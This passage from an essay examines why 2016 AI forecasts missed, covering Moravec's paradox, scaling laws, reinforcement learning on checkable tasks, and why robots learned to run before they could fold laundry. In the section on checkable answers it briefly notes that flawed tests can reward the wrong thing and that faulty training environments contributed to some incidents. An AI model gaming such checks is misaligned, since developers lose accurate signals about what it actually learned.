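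On this account, a skill is hard to copy if it is old and if being better at it greatly helped an animal survive or reproduce. Erdil added the second condition because of cases like communication, which is old but easy for computers. An animal gains little from communicating well if the others around it communicate badly, so selection for it was weak. This is plausible, but adding such a condition also makes it easier to explain any result afterwards.

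Erdil therefore suggests measuring how much people differ in a skill. If evolution has strongly optimized the skill, nearly everyone should be good at it, and the best people should not be far ahead of the average. AI should sooner master skills in which the best people are far ahead of others with equal training. Commenters on a repost of Erdil's essay disagreed about whether this works for movement. One pointed to Olympic gymnasts, whom hardly anyone could match with any amount of practice. Another replied that gymnastics is not an old skill, unlike walking and running. The best marathon time is about two hours, and a healthy 30-year-old could walk the distance in about nine, a ratio of 4.5. An average chess player given 4.5 times as long to think would still lose to a grandmaster. By this measure, running should have been one of the last things robots learned to do well, yet it came earlier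 than forecast.

Erdil also made predictions in December 2024 that we can begin to check. He expected AI to automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, writing and digital art, and parts of management before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. AI's work in mathematics in 2026 fits this very well. The prediction was not very risky, though, because language models were already good at programming and improving quickly at mathematics.

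Nobody has yet run the broad test that Narayanan wants. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) comes closest in size. Schaal had three AI models rate about 19,000 work tasks from the O*NET database on four of Erdil's themes: how much people's performance varies, how much training data exists, how much of the skill is hard to put into words, and how far the brain's methods are ahead of AI's. Management, science and engineering were rated the easiest to automate, and construction, farming and maintenance the hardest. For manual work, the scores run in the opposite direction to Frey and Osborne's. But the ratings don't test the theory, because they are AI models' opinions about what should be easy, and Schaal did not check them against what AI had learned to do.

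### Is open-ended reasoning still unsolved?

Narayanan's case also depends on the state of AI when he wrote. In January 2026 he wrote that reasoning that could replace experts in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research was "still very much unsolved", and that much of his work rests on the idea that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth. Ten months later Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

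Narayanan could reply that mathematics is more like chess than like law. He suggests that AI may reason poorly about law because nothing can check millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately. A computer can check a proof, so his explanation allows for rapid progress in mathematics. Alpöge also worked with the model, so the proof doesn't show that AI can replace a mathematician.

But mathematics is not closed in the way chess is. The rules of logic determine which steps are valid but not which ideas are worth trying, and choosing those ideas is much of what makes a famous conjecture hard. After 2026, it is difficult to call superhuman reasoning in mathematics a myth. Narayanan's doubts about law, medicine and running a company are less affected, because success in those fields often depends on facts nobody has collected and judgements that can't be checked quickly.

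### The paradox and ten milestones

Suppose a forecaster in 2016 had adjusted the survey's median dates according to the paradox, moving a date later if the task depended mainly on perception and movement, and earlier if it depended mainly on abstract reasoning. The paradox would have given no clear answer for tasks that mix the two or fit neither.

| Milestone | Change to the date | What happened | Result |
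|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | Later | Late | Hit |
| Assemble any LEGO set | Later | Late | Hit |
| Win a 5 km race on two legs | Later | Early | Miss |
| Prove publishable theorems | Earlier | Early | Hit |
| Match the best Putnam contestants | Earlier | Early | Hit |
| Write simple Python programs | Earlier | Early | Hit |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | Unclear: strategy, but also fast perception and action | Late | No clear answer |
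| Beat the best Angry Birds players | Unclear: planning, but also judging how objects fly and fall | Late | No clear answer |
| Write a good school history essay | Unclear: language | Early | No clear answer |
| Translate like an untrained bilingual | Unclear: language | Roughly on time | No clear answer |

The forecaster gets five of the six clear cases right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 11% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not strong. The cases are also not independent, since theorems and the Putnam contest are both mathematics, and laundry and LEGO both need skilled hands. Knowing how the tasks turned out also makes it easier to decide which ones count as abstract reasoning. Finally, AI researchers chose the milestones because they found them interesting, which is the kind of sample Narayanan criticizes.

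A cruder rule, moving every physical milestone later and every cognitive one earlier, would do almost as well as the paradox. A forecaster using it would get the same five hits and the same miss, and would also be right about the essay but wrong about StarCraft II and Angry Birds. The paradox does give forecasters a reason to be careful about games that need quick perception, but those who only leave the dates for these games unchanged gain little from the warning.

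The paradox's wrong prediction about running is harder to excuse. Moravec's 1998 article on computer hardware describes human abilities as a landscape that slowly floods as computers improve. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands and theorem proving in the foothills, while locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the highest peaks. The paradox treats both running and folding laundry as ancient physical skills, so it doesn't explain why running came so much sooner. That difference has more to do with the physics of touching and moving objects.

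### Why language is the hardest case

Language evolved much later than sight or movement, so by age alone it should be fairly easy for machines. Erdil says it is therefore unsurprising that fluent chatbots came before independent robots, though he wrote this two years after ChatGPT appeared.

Earlier believers in the paradox expected language and common sense to be hard for computers. In 1991 Moravec grouped common sense with perception and movement, at which he thought computers were a million times worse than people. His example was a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no knowledge of people, diseases or bicycles. In 1998 he expected machines to converse as intelligently as any human on any subject only once computers had matched people at even the abilities hardest for machines. Brooks also thought language was hard. In *The Rise of the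 Machines Is Not Going as We Expected* (Discover, 2010), he set robot researchers the goals of matching a two-year-old at recognising objects and a four-year-old at using language.

These were reasonable views. People use language effortlessly from early childhood, and it draws on a great deal of unspoken knowledge about the world. The paradox normally assumes that effortless skills evolved long ago, but language is recent. A forecaster who judged by effort would therefore have grouped language with walking, as hard for machines, while one who judged by evolutionary age would have grouped it with chess, as easy. Language models picked up much of the necessary common sense from text, which neither Moravec nor Brooks seems to have expected. That success depended on the amount of writing available to learn from, which isn't a factor in the original paradox.

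### From a ranking to a date

The paradox had been in print for 28 years when AI researchers answered the 2016 survey, and many of them must have known about it. They still expected a laundry robot within a few years, so people can evidently know that a task is hard without knowing how long it will take.

To predict when machines will acquire a skill, a forecaster also needs a theory of what is holding them back. Moravec thought it was computing power, and his forecast was good for hardware but not for robots. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) recommends also looking at how much training data exists for a task and how hard it is to tell a system whether it has succeeded. Such limits can ease quickly, as they did for vision with graphics chips, and machines may then acquire within a few years a skill that had been out of reach for decades.

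The paradox is more useful for predicting the order in which AI will master tasks than the dates. Anyone who took Moravec seriously in 2023 would have questioned the survey's forecast that robots would wire houses before AI solved famous open problems in mathematics. But the paradox would not help that person say whether robots will be wiring houses in 2035 or 2060.

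## Why did language and mathematics come early?

Moravec's paradox ranks skills by how evolution shaped them. It leaves out how developers would train machines, and training changed most after 2016. Many respondents to that year's survey probably pictured a separate system for each task, as the wording encouraged them to. The question about writing Python allowed the system little more than some examples of sorting, and one about translating speech in a new language gave it subtitled films to learn from. Developers instead trained one kind of network to predict the next word of ordinary text, and it learned to translate, write essays, answer questions and program. They then had it practise on problems whose answers a program can check, which made it much better at mathematics and code.

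### Learning to predict the next word

*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how language models are trained. Developers start with a network whose adjustable numbers are random. The network takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The training program then adjusts the numbers so that the token that actually follows would have been slightly more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the right answers.

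The loss measures how badly the network predicts:

Loss = −(1/*T*) × Σ ln *p*(*xₜ*)

Here *T* is the number of tokens and *p*(*xₜ*) is the probability that the network gave to the token at position *t*, based on all the tokens before it. Raschka (2026), *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example sentence "I really like chocolate". If the network gives "chocolate" a probability of 10% after the first three words, that token adds −ln 0.1 = 2.30 to the sum. At 50%, it adds 0.69.

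To lower its loss, a network has to learn more than grammar. To predict what follows an English sentence and the words "in French:", it has to translate. To predict the number after "therefore *x* =" in a textbook, it has to solve the equation or have memorised the answer. One objective therefore rewards many abilities, and developers don't have to decide in advance which ones they want. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most techniques in modern AI use what a single predictor has learned from a very large body of data, although they may look like a collection of techniques for particular abilities.

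Pachocki also calls the predictor a compressor, because prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent. The better a program predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store it. He (2026), in *tufazip*, compressed a billion bytes of Wikipedia to about 105 million, including the decompression program, using a small network of the same general type as a language model.

Text suits this kind of training unusually well. A huge amount of it was already on the internet, written for other reasons and easy to copy, whereas nobody had been recording what hands feel as they fold a shirt. Text also contains the results of centuries of human thought. And the network learns from every token, so a thousand-word essay gives it more than a thousand predictions to correct, while a game of Go gives a player one result at the end. But text mostly lacks the thinking that led to the results it records.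 A published proof, for example, leaves out the failed attempts, and developers needed the second kind of training to make up for that.

### How loss falls with size and data

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, published the first widely used scaling laws for language models. The programming podcast CoRecursive summarises the finding: loss falls as a power law in computing, data and the size of the network. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind combined size and data in one formula:

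L(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

- *L* is the loss on text the network has not seen.
- *N* is the number of adjustable numbers in the network, called parameters.
- *D* is the number of tokens it trains on.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinite text, because people's next words are never fully predictable.
- *A* and *B* set how much loss a limited network and limited text add.
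- *a* and *b* set how quickly those two penalties shrink.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. With these values we can compare two DeepMind models that needed roughly the same amount of computing to train:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, *N* | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens, *D* | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
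| Penalty for limited size, *A*/*N*ᵃ | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for limited text, *B*/*D*ᵇ | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla was a quarter of the size of Gopher but performed better because it was trained on nearly five times as much text. This was an important correction to "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020), which had recommended putting most extra computing into larger networks. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data in 2024 and got different constants, so the original fit is a better guide to the form of the scaling law than to its exact values.

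The formula also gives diminishing returns. Doubling both the model's size and its training text takes about four times as much computing, but would lower Chinchilla's predicted loss only from 1.94 to 1.89.

A company could now estimate a model's loss before paying to train it, which made very large training runs a much safer investment. But nobody had a formula for predicting a model's abilities from its loss. *Pretraining Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that researchers had done less work on forecasting how well models solve mathematical problems or write code than on forecasting how well they predict text or answer multiple-choice questions.

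### OpenAI's record of loss

Pachocki's November 2026 post gives the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on code from the company's own software that the models had not trained on. *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports the main figures. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI had been trying its models on open mathematical problems for more than a year, and when the loss reached about 0.76, solutions began to appear one after another in staff chat threads.

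A loss of 0.91 means that the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 40% on (geometric) average, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. A forecaster would have no reason to expect new mathematics from this increase alone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

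The decline in loss sped up in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Under the scaling law alone, the decline should have slowed, so something besides model size and data probably changed.

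OpenAI may simply have fallen behind on this kind of training. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that the company had failed to scale it up for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research at once. The measurement may also be flawed. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the older models split text into tokens differently, which would distort the comparison, and notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Broader measures of ability don't show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

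The flat part of the curve matters more to the history of the forecasts than the drop. Loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Better next-word prediction therefore can't explain much of AI's progress in that period, from doing school algebra unreliably to winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Practising on answers that a program can check

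The rest came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens whatever worked. For mathematics and code it goes roughly like this:

1. Developers give a trained language model a problem with a checkable answer.
2. The model writes many attempts, including its working.
3. A program marks each attempt, by comparing the final number, running the code against tests, or checking a proof in Lean.
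4. The training program adjusts the network so that the steps in successful attempts become more probable.

Reinforcement learning only works if some attempts succeed. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If *p* is 1%, a hundred tries give a 63% chance and 500 tries give 99%. If *p* is one in a billion, 500 tries are almost certain to fail, and the model has nothing to learn from. Next-word training had to come first because it raised *p* from practically zero. Forecasters in 2016 had just seen reinforcement learning help a program beat a Go champion, and they knew about programs that predicted words, but few could have known what would happen when developers combined the two.

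Anthropic's internal ability scores show how much the second stage adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later "reasoning" model o3 had roughly equal loss but scored 127 and 149, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 (*OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应*, 2026).

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov made a broader estimate from models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same loss, ability still rose 52% as fast as among the best downloadable models overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If that applied to the leading companies, about half of recent progress would have come from outside next-word training, but Ivanov isn't sure that it does.

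The timing of recent progress also fits this explanation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so in late 2025. The writer suspects that both companies got the same boost from reinforcement learning at different times. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents helping with its research, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

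Mathematics and programming benefit most because a computer can check answers quickly, almost objectively and at low cost, marking millions of attempts without a human reading any of them. Narayanan thinks legal reasoning lacks this kind of check. Even in code, a badly written test can reward the wrong thing. Anthropic has thousands of training environments with automatic checks, and 凤凰网科技 reports evidence from the company that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

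### Cheap copies and harmless mistakes

Software also has economic advantages that speed up both kinds of training. A failed proof uses a little electricity but doesn't break equipment or injure anyone. A developer can run a million attempts at once on rented chips and keep only the best.

Training is expensive, but a company pays for it once. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). About 30,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed could perform that many operations in roughly three months. The company can then copy the finished model to any number of data centres and offer it to customers everywhere on the same day. Waymo, by contrast, needed about five years to expand from the suburbs of Phoenix to five cities.

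A single model also earns money from translators, programmers and students, so companies could justify spending more on it than they would have on an essay-writing program. This is another reason why the milestones were reached together. If five abilities each have a 10% chance of arriving by some date and are independent, the chance that all five arrive by then is 1 in 100,000. If they all depend on the same advance, the chance is 1 in 10. Respondents who considered each task separately had no reason to think about this shared dependence, and ChatGPT then met five milestones at once.

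### Tasks that should have been early, or late

If this explanation is right, AI should do worst where there is little text to learn from, no quick way to check an answer, or no chance to practise at length. Most of the evidence fits this prediction, though some cases don't fit neatly.

In research for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR tested models on work that calls for judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Plenty of text about philosophy exists, but models have few answers to practise on. Because tasks that are hard to mark are also hard to measure, we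 should be less sure how far behind the models are.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up when reasoning models appeared, but not on WeirdML V2, a test in which a model gets only five chances to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The gains from reinforcement learning may therefore spread less widely than the gains from training on text.

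Games fit this explanation less well. A game score is very easy to check, and losing does no damage. But the 2016 question about learning Atari games allowed only 20 minutes of play, too little for extensive practice. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, such as learning an unfamiliar game from a few examples. Language models became capable without learning efficiently. A person reading eight hours a day would need more than 20,000 years to read Chinchilla's training text. AI was also late on the StarCraft II milestone, which had no such time limit. That may be because DeepMind lost interest after 2019, a reason unrelated to text or checking.

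Translation is a different kind of exception, because it had abundant text but arrived roughly when forecast. Researchers in 2016 already had neural translation programs that were improving quickly, so they gave it a fairly near date. They gave proving theorems a distant date, so it could arrive much earlier than they expected. The training methods explain why an ability arrived, but the size of the forecasting error also depends on how pessimistic people had been.

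### Did anyone predict this from scaling?

Some people had the central idea early. In 2006 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter offered prize money for compressing a sample of Wikipedia, on the grounds that compressing text well requires intelligence. He did not predict when particular abilities would arrive. The numerical predictions in the 2020 scaling paper held up fairly well, but they were predictions of loss rather than of particular abilities. In the same year the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued in the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* that much larger networks trained on simple objectives would keep gaining general abilities, and that most researchers were refusing to see it. This prediction about the direction of progress was impressive, though GPT-3 had already shown some of the results.

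Others used scaling trends to predict the opposite. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who created the MATH benchmark, extended the trend in their own results and estimated that a language model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40%. Google's Minerva passed that score a year later with 540 billion parameters. Its developers had trained it further on mathematical and scientific text, and they used the most common of its many answers to each question. Minerva's performance surprised professional forecasters, although the scaling papers were available to them too.

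Even people who trusted the curves therefore could not use loss to predict when models would prove theorems or write essays, and they still cannot. Pachocki expects another set of transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but nobody knows what those abilities will be, and 虎嗅网 adds that today's tests may not cover them.

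## Why did robots learn to run before they could fold laundry?

Robots learned to run in much the same way as language models learned to solve mathematics problems. They made a huge number of attempts, and a program scored each one. A robot can practise running in a simulator, where falling does no damage. Simulators are much less accurate for shirts, so a laundry robot has to learn mostly from recordings of real movements, which take time and money to collect. Researchers also blame robots' poor sense of touch and the way small errors add up over a long task.

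### Practising in a simulator

Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained walking controllers for two models of humanoid robot. Each took about 15 minutes on a single graphics card of the kind sold for gaming. Sim-to-real training of this sort goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers load a model of the robot's body into the simulator. They know its dimensions, weights, joints and motors because people designed them.
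2. The simulator runs thousands of copies of the robot at once, on flat and rough ground.
3. Many times a second, a neural network takes in the position and speed of each joint and the tilt of the body, and sets a target for every joint.
4. At each step, the program gives points for moving at the requested speed and for staying upright. It takes points away for leaning, crossing the feet or moving jerkily. If anything but a foot touches the ground, the attempt ends.
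5. The simulator varies the robot's weight, the friction of the ground, the response of the motors and the delay before a command takes effect. It also shoves the robot every few seconds.
6. Reinforcement learning makes the movements that earned more points more probable.
7. Engineers copy the network to the real robot. If the robot behaves differently from the simulation, they correct the simulator and train again.

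Varying the simulated physics (domain randomisation) lets the controller work outside the simulator. No simulation is exact, and a controller trained on only one set of physics may depend on details that are wrong. For running, *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied motor strength between 0.8 and 1.2 times its normal value. A controller that works across that range will probably work with the real motors.

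For running, results in simulation and reality are nearly identical. In *SPRINT* (2026), a robot commanded to run at 6 metres per second averaged 5.96 in simulation and 5.91 in reality. In *Push the Limit* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a 1.8-metre humanoid ran 100 metres in about 14 seconds, an average of 7.14 metres per second, with no training on the real machine. It was much slower than the fastest robots at the Beijing games, but it shows how little a robot needs to sense to run. Its controller used no cameras, only the state of the robot's body and a command for speed and direction.

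Engineers still have to design the reward carefully. Above about 4 metres per second, every footfall twists the robot's torso, and the usual reward for turning at the requested rate penalised this natural twisting. Huang and colleagues rewarded the direction of travel instead:

Reward = e^(−*d*/*σ*²) − *βd*, where *d* = 1 − cos *θ*

Here *θ* is the angle between the robot's direction and the target direction, and *σ* and *β* set how strict the reward is. The reward rises slightly whenever the robot gets slightly closer to the target, so the robot can learn from every step. It began leaning up to 25 degrees into bends, although it got no reward specifically for leaning.

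Such a reward is harder to write for folding. A program would have to determine from camera images whether a shirt is closer to being folded than it was a moment ago. Shaking out a tangled shirt can be the right move even if the shirt looks no tidier afterwards.

### Why simulators struggle with cloth and tight fits

A runner touches the ground with two feet, and the ground is usually hard. Huang and colleagues' robot has 17 joints, so 23 numbers describe its posture and its position in space. Describing a shirt as a coarse grid of 50 by 50 points takes 7,500 numbers, and any of those points may touch the table, the gripper or another layer of cloth. The Conversation similarly contrasts a running track, which stays predictable, with a T-shirt, which moves all over when you pick up one corner.

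Contact is also hard to predict because a small error can change the outcome completely. Suppose a two-fingered gripper lifts an object weighing half a kilogram. Friction holds the object only if

2*μN* ≥ *mg*

where *μ* is the coefficient of friction, *N* is the force from each finger and *mg* is the object's weight, 4.9 newtons. If *μ* is 0.5 in the simulator, the robot can learn that 5 newtons from each finger is enough. If the true value is 0.4, it needs 6.1 newtons and drops the object. Practising with many friction values would teach it to squeeze harder, but then it might crush a ripe tomato.

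Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, writes in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025) that simulation works well for flying, walking and even backflips but is "notoriously unreliable" for manipulation. He attributes the errors to constantly changing contacts between edges and surfaces, slight deformation of materials, and friction that depends on microscopic roughness. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

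The division has exceptions. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) reports that robots trained in simulation have managed some rearranging and assembly tasks, although it also counts contact, deformation and differences between materials among the unsolved problems.

### The data gap

Without a good simulator, robots have to learn from recordings of real movements, and there are few of these compared with the amount of text. Arriaga, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Inverse Physics for Neuro-Symbolic Robot Learning*, report that the language model Llama 3 was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Taking 15 trillion as a round number, with 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, gives

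15 trillion × 0.75 ÷ 250 = 45 billion minutes

or about 85,000 years of reading day and night. Goldberg's figure is 100,000 years because it includes images. In August 2025 the largest set of teleoperated robot data that Goldberg knew of covered about one year, which is why he writes of a "100,000-year data gap".

*AIRoA MoMa* (Takanami, Khrapchenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger set, 80,809 hours of work recorded by operators controlling 56 Toyota robots at eight sites. The researchers chose 75 tasks, removed faulty recordings, and trained a model on 15,952 of those hours. The company Generalist AI has half a million hours of real-world data. According to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, the data comes from people doing manual tasks with pincers strapped to their hands, without a robot.

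| Data | Hours | Years without a break |
|---|---|---|
| Text for a large language model, at reading speed | 750 million | 85,000 |
| Videos on YouTube, by Goldberg's figure | 307 million | 35,000 |
| Recordings from hand-worn pincers | 500,000 | 57 |
| Teleoperated Toyota robots, all recordings | 80,809 | 9.2 |
| Teleoperated Toyota robots, used for training | 15,952 | 1.8 |

The text is still more than 9,000 times as long as the robot recordings. The comparison is rough, since an hour of reading and an hour of stacking shelves don't teach equal amounts, and a laundry robot doesn't need all the information on the internet. But the robot recordings are also repetitive, with 205 of their 1,432 task labels accounting for 92% of the time.

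Goldberg jokes about the size of the gap, saying that a general-purpose robot would take 100,000 years at current rates, and the rate has already changed. Money could close much of the gap. If operators cost $20 an hour, 750 million hours would cost $15 billion in wages, less than companies have spent on driverless cars, though the robots would cost extra. Finding enough different homes, objects and tasks to make those hours worth recording would be harder.

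YouTube videos are easier to collect than robot recordings, but they don't show how hard a hand is pressing or exactly where each finger is in three dimensions. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, find this trade-off across all the main sources of robot data. Recordings from the robot itself are the most useful, but they require a machine, an operator and someone to put the objects back after each attempt. Human video and internet images are plentiful but contain less information about how a robot should move.

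### Data or engineering?

In May 2025 six roboticists debated in Atlanta whether data would solve robotics, with Goldberg as moderator. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science Robotics*, summarizes the debate.

Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT argued for having robots learn from data. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Rus said that models based on physical laws can't capture tasks such as folding laundry. Tedrake described a robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of many tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways engineers previously had to program by hand.

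Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park defended mathematical models. Kaelbling warned that without them, systems may work "until they suddenly don't". Billard pointed out that real-world robot data is scarce and tasks vary endlessly. Animesh Garg preferred to combine models with data, because robots trained only on raw data had struggled with unusual cases that a physical model could predict.

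Goldberg expects the data-driven approach to prevail eventually but thinks conventional engineering will produce useful robots sooner. Engineers would first make robots reliable enough to do a narrow job for paying customers, and those robots would then collect data for harder jobs. His example is Ambi Robotics, whose machines have sorted over 100 million packages and gathered 22 years of data in four years. Goldberg co-founded the company, so he isn't a neutral source. The figures show that a useful robot can collect more data than a laboratory, but not that sorting parcels teaches a robot much about folding shirts.

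Running supports both the case for engineered models and the case for learning, because the simulator is a mathematical model built by engineers and the controller is a neural network trained on the simulator's data. Arriaga and colleagues object to this method because it makes a network relearn physics that people already know. That may be wasteful, but it hardly matters for walking, where training takes 15 minutes on one graphics card.

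### Why one robot can't simply copy another

Robots would need less data if they could share it, the way language models can all train on the same text. But an arm movement recorded on one robot may be useless to another with a shorter arm. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai et al., 2026) defines the embodiment gap as the difference between what robots can share and what a particular robot needs in order to act.

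Knowledge transfers best between robots when it has little to do with controlling motors. One robot's data can help another recognise a sleeve or plan the order of folds. But the second robot still needs commands that suit its own joints, a grip that suits its fingers, and a way to stop safely when something goes wrong. Even when two robots receive the same instruction to move a hand five centimetres, they may push an object with different force.

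Takanami and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using 56 robots of the same model. But each robot's joint sensors had slightly different errors, which made the trained controllers drift until the team corrected each robot separately.

Running largely avoids the embodiment gap too. If a company changes a robot's legs, its engineers can change the simulated legs and retrain. Seo and colleagues used nearly the same rewards for both their robots, so they didn't need experience from one robot to work on the other.

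### Does a robot need to feel what it is doing?

Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* argues mainly that companies are collecting the wrong kind of data. Figure and Tesla have said they will train humanoids on video of people working, but people also rely on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors sensitive to light pressure, roughly 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Brooks describes videos in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After researchers numb her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

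Supporters of video training reply that neural networks have learned speech, images and language from large amounts of data. Brooks answers that these successes depended on people first finding a good way to represent the data. Speech systems use frequency bands that telephone engineers had studied, image systems have a structure based on animal vision, and language models begin with text already divided into tokens. Nobody has an equivalent method for recording touch, storing it and playing it back.

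This is a good argument about hands in general but a weak explanation for the laundry forecast. Brooks himself quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who thinks robots can fold towels and T-shirts without touch. The robot only has to pinch and release the cloth, a camera can check the grip, and an error of one to three centimetres does little harm. In Holson's harder laundry test, the robot has to hang up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out and fasten at least one button.

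Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, offer the best evidence that robots can learn from human movement at scale. They trained a model on 20,854 hours of video from cameras worn by people, using software to estimate hand movements. They then added about 50 hours of data from people and only four hours from robots doing similar tasks. The robot had three cameras, and its controller used no touch sensors. It separated single cards from a deck, unscrewed bottle caps and moved liquid with a syringe. Across five tasks, the average success rate was 54% higher than without training on human data.

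The hand positions in the videos were only estimates, but they were accurate enough to help. Goldberg had thought data from ordinary video was too unreliable for robot learning, which now looks too pessimistic. Shirt rolling requires less precise control than the other tasks, so it needed only 20 robot demonstrations, compared with 100 for each of the others. This supports Holson's view of laundry.

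But Zheng and colleagues ran only ten trials per trained model on most tasks, and their testers used an image overlay to place the objects in nearly the same positions each time. Those results don't show that a robot without touch can work as quickly and reliably as a factory worker, the standard Brooks has in mind.

One reader of Brooks's essay pointed out that sceptics had once said the same about language, arguing that a machine couldn't master words without experience of the things they refer to. Language models did so anyway. Enough video might likewise make up for missing touch, although text contains many explicit facts about the world, while a video of a hand doesn't directly show how hard it is gripping.

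Some researchers have begun to record touch. Takanami and colleagues measured forces at the robot's wrist 100 times a second, and Ye and colleagues list one dataset with more than 1,000 hours of touch data. Much larger datasets often leave touch out. *Xperience-10M*, with 10,000 hours of human activity, lists video, sound, depth and body movement among its recordings, but not touch.

### Small errors over a long task

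A robot that usually succeeds at each step can still fail at most long tasks. If each of *n* steps works with probability *p*, and failures are independent, the chance that all of them work is *pⁿ*:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

This arithmetic assumes that one failed step ruins the whole task. If the robot can notice a failure and put it right with probability *r*, the success rate per step becomes

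*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*

If a robot gets each step right 99% of the time and corrects 90% of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step is 99.9%, the same as if it made a tenth as many mistakes. This raises its chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 90%.

Takanami and colleagues' robots succeeded in 60 of 70 single-step trials, or 86%. Their recorded tasks have up to 21 steps. At 86% per step, a robot would complete all 21 steps only 4% of the time. If it noticed every failure and could retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, that would rise to 65%. But a second attempt is often harder, because the first may have knocked a bottle over or sent it rolling under a shelf.

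Robots get little practice at recovering from mistakes. Of the roughly four million recordings that Takanami and colleagues used for training, only 0.06% were labelled as failures. Some successful recordings surely contain small corrections, but a robot that copies them is seldom shown how to rescue a badly failed attempt. Domae and colleagues classified 21 methods or groups of methods by the main work each leaves to do on a new robot. None fell into the category for safety and recovery, which they take as a sign that researchers have neglected the problem.

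Compounding errors can't be the whole explanation, though, because running involves more movements than folding. At two metres a stride, five kilometres takes 2,500 strides. If one bad stride always caused a fall, the robot would need a success rate of 99.996% per stride to have a 90% chance of finishing. But it can correct a bad stride with the next one. It has practised recovering as much as running, because in the simulator it was shoved, tripped by rough ground and given weak motors.

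### Cost, wear and safety

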